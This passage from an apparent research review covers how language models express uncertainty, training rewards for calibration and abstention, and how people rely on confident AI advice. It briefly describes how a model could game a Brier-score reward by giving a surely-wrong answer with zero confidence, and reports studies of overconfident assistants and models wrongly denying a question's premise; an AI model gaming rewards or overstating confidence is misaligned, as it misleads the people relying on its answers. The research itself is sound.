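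Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They put one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt, as if another document had stated it, and checked whether the model repeated it. A model that lacks a fact should tend to repeat the guess, while one that has learned that many continuations are possible should not. A small network behaved this way in an artificial task where some questions had fixed answers and others got a new random answer each time. On real text, the method scored between 0.68 and 0.71 for LLaMA 7B and 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, and it failed on the Pythia models.

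This is evidence that models have some ability to tell the two apart, but it doesn't yet show that they can do so on unforecastable questions. The labels depend on what the larger model has learned, so if neither model has seen a stranger's birthday, the method gives it the same label as a future coin toss. Also, much of the uncertainty in ordinary text is about which words a writer will choose, and a model could be good at recognising that without being able to recognise an unpredictable event.

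Other researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty using only a model's answers. Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, use iterative prompting, which feeds earlier answers back to the model to see whether they affect the next one. Later work has mostly moved to a different problem. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, study aleatoric uncertainty that comes from ambiguity, as in "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name the sport. Their method lists the possible meanings of a question without answering it, and detects ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for methods that compare answers. Both figures are low, and success would not carry over to forecasts, because a user can resolve ambiguity by clarifying the question but can't make a coin toss predictable that way.

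Nahum and colleagues also describe how consistent answers can hide uncertainty. A model that lacks knowledge may give the same educated guess for every meaning of a question, even though it has no good reason to favour that guess.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues had shown in 2022 that a model can learn to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what a model learns in the process. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options. The models answered without reasoning first. For each question, the researchers recorded two properties of the probabilities that a model gave to the options. Accuracy is the probability on the correct option. Consistency measures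 how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j ,$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $p_j$ the probability of option $j$. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a consistency of 0, and one that always picks the same option has a consistency of 1. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right, and 0.01 if it is wrong.

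Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). The researchers then fine-tuned each model, together with a probe on its network, to predict its accuracy before answering. On topics left out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73. Part of that gain may come from the change in measurement, since confidence was read from the probe after training but stated by the models as a number before it.

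The models were all trained to predict accuracy, but they often learned to predict consistency. The results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, show the difference between the two.

| | Correlation of trained confidence with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, new but similar problems | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model was badly overconfident when it consistently chose the same wrong answer. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level for four options, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, it predicted its failures almost perfectly.

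To find out whether similarity was the reason, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but tracked their consistency on science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, their confidence tracked consistency on every dataset. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the models' confidence was to their consistency. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training.

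The researchers compare consistency tracking to introspection. A model can detect how concentrated its own beliefs are on any subject, so the skill transfers across subjects. They compare accuracy tracking to learning someone's strengths by watching them, which works only for the kinds of question observed. Introspection cannot distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one, so they suspect that a model may be unable to detect errors it makes consistently.

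All the questions in the study had known answers, but the result suggests a serious problem for unforecastable ones. Consistency is a good guide to confidence only if a model's answers vary as much as the outcomes do. A base model asked at what age a 25-year-old man will die might give many different ages, which would correctly indicate doubt. Training on checked answers rewards a model for giving its best guess every time. A model that always answers "85" has a consistency of 1, but its chance of being right to within a year is about 10%. If its confidence follows consistency, it will be most overconfident on questions for which everyone would make the same best guess.

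Accuracy tracking could work better here. A forecaster can learn that guesses of a certain kind come true one time in ten without any insight into the case at hand. Life tables work the same way. But if that skill doesn't extend far beyond questions like those in the training data, as it didn't for these models, developers would have to train models on the outcomes of the kinds of questions people will ask.

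### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Training of that sort needs a reward that depends on the stated probability. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and the Brier score is one example. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected Brier score is, as before,

$$B(p) = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2 .$$

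Only the second term depends on $p$, so the score is lowest, and therefore best, at exactly $p = q$.

A model that can choose its own answers could exploit this reward if it were the only one. Even with perfectly stated confidence, an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected Brier score of 0.09. An answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, scores a perfect 0. Asked for someone's age at death, the model would do best to say "300" and add that it was sure this was wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding a point for a right answer. The expected reward becomes

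$$q - B(p) = q^2 - (p-q)^2 ,$$

so the model still does best by stating the true chance, and it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With this reward, "85, and I'm 10% sure" earns an average of 0.01. "85, and I'm 90% sure" earns −0.63.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions.

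| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On both tests, the calibration error (ECE) in the middle row equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed 100% confidence every time. The AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with this. The base model's average confidence can't have been above about 93%, so rewarding only right answers removed what little doubt it expressed. The ECE on HotpotQA improved only because the model got more answers right.

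The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The improvement on other datasets was smaller, as the results of Yax and colleagues would suggest. When the model gave several mutually exclusive answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidence in them added up to about 100%, but on other datasets the total was still too high.

The experiment also shows that calibration on HotpotQA depended more on the incentive than on the opportunity to reflect. Telling the model trained only on right answers to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

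Every question in the study had a knowable answer, but the derivation holds whether $q$ reflects ignorance or chance. Damani and colleagues note that their formulation doesn't distinguish the two. A model can therefore earn the maximum reward by reporting the right confidence, without telling an unpredictable event from an unfamiliar fact or giving its user the right reason for doubt.

### Training on outcomes decided by chance

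Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested whether this kind of training works when outcomes are random. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own hidden chance of "yes", and a random draw settled each answer. They trained a minimal program, not a language model, which learned what probability to state for each category. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the program gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule.

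Two common training methods produced almost perfect calibration, with expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.002 and 0.005. A third, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers often use to train reasoning models, produced an ECE of 0.239. It led the model to assign 1% to every category whose true probability was below one half and 99% to every category above it.

GRPO works by sampling several responses to a question and comparing their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each one, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division causes the overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and a model tries two forecasts, 80% and 99%, with the Brier score as the penalty. If the event happens, the 99% forecast scores better by 0.04. If it doesn't, the 99% forecast scores worse by 0.34. On average, the 99% forecast is worse by

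$$0.2 \times 0.34 - 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.036 .$$

After the division, the two gaps are the same size. The 99% forecast gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$. Training then reinforces the overconfident forecast, because the rare, large penalty no longer counts for more than the frequent gain.

When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, GRPO's ECE fell to 0.002. The same happened when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. On genes it had not trained on, its ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. The accuracy of its yes-or-no predictions was nearly the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

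These results come closest to showing that a model can learn to state irreducible odds. The simulated program needed a suitable reward and about 500 past outcomes in each category, but it didn't have to recognise chance as such. Knight called this kind of case "risk". Booms are different because nobody has 500 comparable ones to learn from.

### Training on resolved forecasts

Real events offer a compromise, because each one is unique but thousands of them resolve every month. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on events, and another 100,000 generated by software. For each question, the model saw earlier news headlines, stated a probability and received the negative Brier score as its reward. The events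 were fixed, so the model could not improve its score by choosing an answer that was sure to be wrong. The test used 1,265 later questions.

| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

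ReMax, another training method, doesn't divide by the standard deviation either, like the modified GRPO. On a test of this size, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.03 by chance, so the training removed roughly half of the excess above that level. With standard GRPO, the model drifted towards extremes, putting 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 8% for modified GRPO. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the standard GRPO model gave a probability of zero, although in its reasoning it called the outcome only extremely unlikely.

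The market's much better Brier score shows that some of the trained model's remaining uncertainty came from ignorance. The model could still be well calibrated as long as its probabilities reflected that ignorance.

Later studies found similar gains. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used about 2,100 questions to train an open model that could search for evidence. The model's ECE on 265 new questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any frontier model in the comparison. With so few questions, chance alone would normally produce an error of about 0.07. The trained model's lead over the frontier models was largest on the 104 questions with a market price between 30% and 70%. An overconfident forecaster loses most on questions that are close to even, so this is some of the best evidence that such training helps on unforecastable questions. It isn't conclusive, because a better forecaster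 can also know something the market has missed.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions, whose answers nobody knows when the model makes its forecast. Both the Brier score and the ECE improved over eight days of training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a model may already have read the outcomes of resolved questions. Live questions avoid this problem. Rewarding a model for a confident "forecast" of something it remembers would teach it the wrong lesson about the future. Turtel and colleagues saw a version of this problem when repeated passes through the same questions led to severe overfitting, so they showed the model each question once, in date order.

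Questions such as "Who will be the next prime minister?" are harder to train on because the model must also think of the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a reward combining accuracy with the Brier score worked best on them. The paper suggests that the Brier score alone may discourage a model from trying new answers, because when its confidence is low, the score hardly depends on whether the answer is right. On the version of the score that Goel and colleagues use, a right answer stated with 5% confidence scores only 0.10 higher than a wrong one. This could be a problem for questions with many possible answers, such as those asking for a date, where even the best answer deserves low confidence.

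Most of these studies report a pooled calibration error, which doesn't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident, or how they did on the least predictable questions. They also cover forecasts of single events rather than forecast ranges for quantities such as prices or case counts.

### Correcting forecasts afterwards

Instead of retraining a model, a developer can adjust its probabilities with a formula. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater did this in the AIA Forecaster, a system that combines ten forecasts from language models. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that the models hedged too much, for example by saying 60% when the true probability was nearer 85%. Their correction, a form of Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by $\sqrt{3}$:

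$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \sqrt{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

This adjustment corrects underconfidence by moving forecasts away from 50%. It turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 20% into 8%, and leaves 50% unchanged. On one set of ForecastBench questions, it improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.114 to 0.108.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training makes models overconfident, especially as Alur and colleagues suspect that learning from human ratings caused the hedging. But averaging can also make forecasts too cautious, because each run may have found different evidence pointing the same way. The superforecasters' forecasts on the same benchmark were also too cautious and needed almost exactly the same correction, with a best multiplier of 1.72 compared with $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

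A correction that improves forecasts on average can worsen them on unforecastable questions. If a model assigns a 60% probability to what is really a coin toss, the correction raises it to 67% and nearly triples the penalty for miscalibration, from 0.01 to 0.029. The correction cannot distinguish a cautious forecast about a predictable event from a slightly overconfident one about an unpredictable event. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that it helps only when the original forecast is on the correct side of 50%.

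The direction of the error can also differ between systems. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a follow-up from the same group, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with a search tool, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse. They had more success with a small language model that read the reasoning behind several related forecasts and reconciled them. For example, if a candidate has a 30% chance of winning by at least one point, the chance of winning by at least five points can't be higher. This method improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The chances of mutually exclusive, exhaustive outcomes must also add up to 100%, and violations of that rule fell by about 90%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

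Consistent forecasts aren't necessarily calibrated, however. A model that gives a 95% chance of a crash next year and a 5% chance of no crash is consistent but may be overconfident.

### Training models to decline

A developer can also reward a model for declining to answer. *Abstain-R1* describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way. The questions it defines as unanswerable include those whose answer is objectively unavailable, as well as those with missing information or a false premise. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

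| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

When a question has an answer that the model hasn't learned, a wrong guess gets a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. The scheme rewards the model for detecting that a question can't be answered, but not for recognising the limits of its own knowledge. It therefore uses labelled examples to teach the model to tell the unpredictable from the unknown. The trained model handled unanswerable questions much better than the model it started from, and about as well as far larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1, so this ability doesn't have to come from scale.

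There is less evidence for forecasts. The reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, some of which lacked a necessary condition. Questions with unavailable answers could have appeared only in the earlier training on worked examples, and one of the main tests drew on the same collections as those examples. The reward also does not encourage the model to give a base rate, so an answer to a lifespan question could earn full marks without giving the odds.

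In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own failures, without labels for which problems are too hard. A success earns a reward of 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know", earns an amount $c$ in between. In principle, the model should attempt a problem only when its chance of success is above $c$, but standard training could produce a model that always fell back. In a maze task, this happened at every value of $c$ they tried from 0.3 upwards, while at 0.1 the model stopped falling back. Once a model nearly always does one thing, it rarely tries the alternatives, so the training signal fades.

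Their remedy is to maximise a different quantity,

$$(1-c)\ln P(\text{success}) + c \ln\bigl(1 - P(\text{error})\bigr),$$

which drops steeply as success becomes very unlikely or error nearly certain. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting ($c = 0.8$) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points. The model had evidently been able to identify most of the problems it would get wrong. Again the missing element was the incentive, at least for problems that someone more skilled could solve.

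The remedy would work less well on an unforecastable question. If a model's attempts succeed with probability $a$, where $a < c$, the quantity above is highest when the model attempts the question in a fraction $(1-c)/(1-a)$ of conversations. If a guess at an age at death has a 10% chance of success and $c = 0.8$, even a model trained to the ideal solution would name an age in about 22% of conversations.

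Getting models to decline some questions can also make them withhold useful answers to others. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, measured this trade-off with 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft and 300 about features added after the models' reference documents ended. When given a prompt, taken from an earlier benchmark, that restricted them to the supplied text, the models declined many of the answerable questions. A higher abstention rate from such a prompt doesn't show that a model has become better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

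Across 27 models, larger ones answered more accurately (a rank correlation of +0.60), but neither size nor release date was significantly related to how often models admitted that they lacked the answer. When the models had no documents to consult, switching on extended reasoning made 8 of 13 admit this less often and none more often. In many of the cases where a model stopped admitting that it lacked the answer, it denied the question's premise instead. For example, when asked how much protection copper horse armour gives in a video game, Qwen3 32B reasoned at length and replied that no such item existed, although the game had added it after the documents ended. Counting denials as abstentions changed the results for reasoning and release date.

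These questions have answers now, but the reference documents ended before the new features existed. A model that treats anything missing from its records as impossible would make the same mistake about a kind of crash that has never happened.

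## What this means for people who take advice from AI

Overconfidence does the most harm when the person asking can't notice it. People can check a chatbot's answer about the capital of Kiribati in seconds, but if they ask whether to sell a house before prices fall, they have to decide long before they can find out whether the answer was right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant that had been told which answer to argue for. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistants 67% of the time and the always-wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed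 the always-right assistants 38% of the time and the always-wrong ones 48% of the time.

An assistant's good record also made its bad advice more persuasive. In the first experiment, assistants that had argued for the right answer four times in a row shifted participants' confidence by an average of 45 points in the fifth conversation. The shift was 46 points when the fifth answer was false, though only 24 people were in that group. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to argue for falsehoods, but they also build up a record, almost entirely on questions that users can check. A more capable model gets more of those right and so earns more trust, while its guess at the year of the next crash may be no better than a weaker model's. People can therefore rely too much on its forecasts even if its stated confidence never changes.

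People also get too little feedback on forecasts to correct for an adviser's overconfidence quickly. Suppose an adviser gives 80% confidence to predictions that are no better than coin tosses. It has about a 19% chance of getting at least four of the first five right, which would make its confidence look justified. Most people make only about five major decisions about houses or pensions in their lives.

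### How people read a confident answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between a model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so less well, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

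In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure") and length of the model's explanations. People rightly trusted hedged answers less, but they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text didn't help them spot errors. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging whether the answers were correct, but their own choices were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

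Knowing how uncertain a prediction is can change what a person should do. In the US life table used earlier, 36% of men alive at 25 are still alive at 84. A man who is told he will live to 78 and plans for his savings to run out at 84 has more than a one-in-three chance of outliving them. If he knew how uncertain the prediction was, he could plan for a longer life, even without a better prediction.

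*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines how readers of different languages respond to confident wording. The researchers had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each language, using phrases that expressed certainty or doubt, and counted how often the strongly worded answers were wrong. They also recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs. These participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Multiplying the error rate by the rate of reliance estimates how often someone would rely on a confident error.

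| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o wrong when strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on confident errors, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B wrong when strongly worded | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated reliance on confident errors, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

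The more capable model was much safer in every language because it was right more often. It loses that advantage on an unforecastable question. If a model confidently predicts a year of death with a 10% chance of being right to within a year, and English readers trust it as often as they did here, they would rely on a wrong answer about 60% of the time ($0.66 \times 0.9$). This is only an illustration, since readers may trust predictions less than answers about geography.

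GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the bilingual participants also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues suggest that readers discount hedges in a language where hedging is common. They also note that people rely even more on statements with no marker of confidence than on emphatic ones, so a chatbot may be most persuasive when it simply writes "2028".

Probabilities are less ambiguous as numbers than as words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each, and found that models often use the same expressions differently. For example, models tended to write "possible" when they were surer of an answer than a human reader would assume.

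### Forecasting with an AI's help

Help from an overconfident assistant can still be better than little help. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant designed to follow superforecasters' methods, and others could consult one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no numerical predictions. Without one question that had produced extreme results, the gain was 41% with the careful assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that bad calibration made the assistant less helpful. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out, the experiment doesn't show why either assistant helped.

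The average may hide large differences between users. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 77 people forecast events traded on Polymarket. Some had access to a language model, and Ming sorted these people afterwards by how they had used it.

| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
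| Used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

Those who used the model to check a guess did worse than people with no AI, and their average score was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. They must often have been confidently wrong, which fits Ming's description of them using the model to confirm what they already believed. But there were only nine of them, and people chose their own way of working, so the way they used the model may not have caused the result. The questions also seem to have been mostly predictable, since the market's score of 0.035 is what a calibrated forecaster would expect on events with a 96% chance. The study therefore offers little guidance on how such habits affect forecasts when nobody knows the answer.

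Asking a second chatbot is a natural safeguard, but a weak one. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by roughly

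$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{3}.$$

If the errors of three AI models have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15% of the squared error expected from relying on one. At a correlation of 0.2, which Spiro gives as typical of human forecasters, averaging three forecasts would remove more than half.

Spiro concludes that the models share the same biases. But some of the correlation between their errors would appear without any bias, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, even though their judgment is sound. Either way, when three chatbots agree on the year a boom will end, their agreement is little evidence that anyone can know it.

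### Forecasts of AI progress

Many people now ask for advice that depends on how fast AI will improve, such as what to study or whether a job will last. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous math problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

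If an event happens after an AI gave it a 5% chance, that doesn't prove the forecast was wrong, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Someone who follows twenty unrelated 5% forecasts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen, and people will write about that event.

If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 5% chance, that is still evidence against the forecast. Suppose a second forecaster had said 50%, which made the event ten times as likely. Someone who had been 90% sure that the first forecaster had the odds right, and 10% sure that the second did, should now be only about 47% sure of the first. More cases would give stronger evidence. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 5% chance each and those odds are right, three or more of the events will happen only about 1% of the time.

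Todd (2026) lists several forecasts that underestimated AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which test hard mathematics and programming, were higher than most people's.

| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
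| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | \$90 billion (superforecasters) | \$100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts about mathematics missed by even more. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

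A calibrated forecaster's median should be too low about half the time. Four independent results would all exceed it only once in sixteen tries, and ten only about once in a thousand. But these results aren't independent, since a single unexpected acceleration in AI would raise both test scores and revenue, so four misses may be little more evidence of a bias than one. The error's recurrence matters more, because forecasters had repeated chances to correct it. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a special problem.

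The forecasting record is also mixed. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's revenue forecast of \$225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The errors concern AI's capabilities and revenue, so they would not justify raising every forecast about its effects on jobs.

Todd attributes the misses partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent speed-up would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which continued. Merrill and colleagues found the opposite mistake on epidemics and house prices, where capable models gave too much weight to growth that then stopped. A rule such as "expect the trend to break" would have improved forecasts of house prices in 2005 but worsened forecasts of AI in 2025, and nobody could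 have been sure beforehand which case they were in.

Little evidence exists on whether language models forecast AI research better than people do. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 AI-related advances. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly, which is close to guessing. GPT-4o is several generations old. Many of the events had also already happened when the participants answered, although participants were told to skip any they recognised.

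### "If I do this, what will happen?"

People who want advice usually need to know the effect of a choice, and even a perfectly calibrated forecast can mislead them about that. Consider a hypothetical economy where demand is weak in half of all markets, and a firm wants to know whether cutting its prices would stop its sales from falling. Firms facing weak demand are more likely to cut prices, so 80% of the firms that cut are in weak markets, compared with 20% of those that don't.

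| Chance that sales fall | Weak demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|
| After a price cut | 60% | 10% |
| Without a price cut | 70% | 20% |

A price cut helps by ten points in either market. But a forecaster who looks at what usually follows a price cut finds

$$P(\text{fall} \mid \text{cut}) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 50\%,$$

$$P(\text{fall} \mid \text{no cut}) = 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 30\%.$$

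Both figures correctly answer a conditional question, and together they make the cut look harmful. The causal question is what would happen if the firm cut its prices regardless of demand, which Lee and colleagues write as $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$. In this example, the probability is 35% with the cut and 45% without it.

Conditional questions by themselves have been hard for AI. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditionals, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. Alexander suggests answering causal questions by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and changing only the choice, as the table above does for demand,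 but knows of no study of how well this works. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide from FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, directs customers to a separate tool when they control the condition.

Li and colleagues tested models on causal questions in the altered Freeciv games described earlier. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but judged its size poorly, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it. The tests also included placebo changes, which should have had little or no effect on the game, and models revised their forecasts about as much for these as for real changes. A user who mentions an irrelevant detail may therefore get a noticeably different forecast.

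The same study had four models advise an AI player in 36 games. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, but its advice lowered the player's score by 0.66 points compared with letting the player review its own plan. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.40 and 1.28 points, respectively. In one game, the player had treated a possible defeat as certain. Claude's advice corrected this and concentrated the remaining money on one defender, which saved two cities. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are a reason not to choose an adviser on its forecasting rank alone.

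The results are better for real policies. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) asked six models to forecast the results of economic studies from the studies' published plans. Nearly all the studies were randomised experiments, and their results came out after the models' training data ended. The sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, tested on the 21 most recent papers, had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

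The models' ranges were also close to calibrated. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results. For GPT-5.1, which had the earliest training cutoff, they contained only 65%. Ranges tended to be wider where errors were larger, so the models had some ability to tell which effects were harder to predict. This is among the best evidence that recent models can state their uncertainty about quantities nobody has yet measured.

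Economic experiments are relatively easy to forecast, however. A plan specifies the treatment, the outcome and the participants, and many experiments resemble earlier studies. The result is also an average over a group, which is far more predictable than what will happen to one person. A model that correctly forecasts how much a training scheme raises average earnings may still be unable to predict whether the scheme will help the person asking.

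### What an adviser could say, and what it costs

If asked how long a 25-year-old American man will live, an adviser could answer that he has about an 86% chance of dying between the ages of 57 and 97, according to US life tables, that nobody can narrow this down to a year, and that a serious diagnosis would change the estimate. That answer gives a base rate and its source, a range, the kind of uncertainty, and something that would change the forecast.

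If an AI gives a source for a base rate, the user can check it and object that the cases are not comparable, but the base rate may not improve the forecast. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports that instructions such as starting with the base rate made no significant difference to accuracy after correction for the number of prompts. A base rate drawn from few cases is also less certain than it looks. If four of the last ten comparable booms ended within three years, the base rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, and that range assumes the next boom resembles those ten.

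A range wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty is often still narrow enough to base a decision on. Suppose that protecting a house against flooding costs \$1,000 and would prevent a loss of \$10,000. On average, protection pays if the chance of a flood is above 10%. An estimate of "somewhere between 20% and 50%" therefore settles the question, whereas being told that "nobody can predict floods" doesn't help. A range of 2% to 30% wouldn't settle it, but the user would know that more information might be worth paying for. For quantities that have been growing fast, a model's upper limit may be absurdly high, so it helps to ask what would have to happen to reach it.

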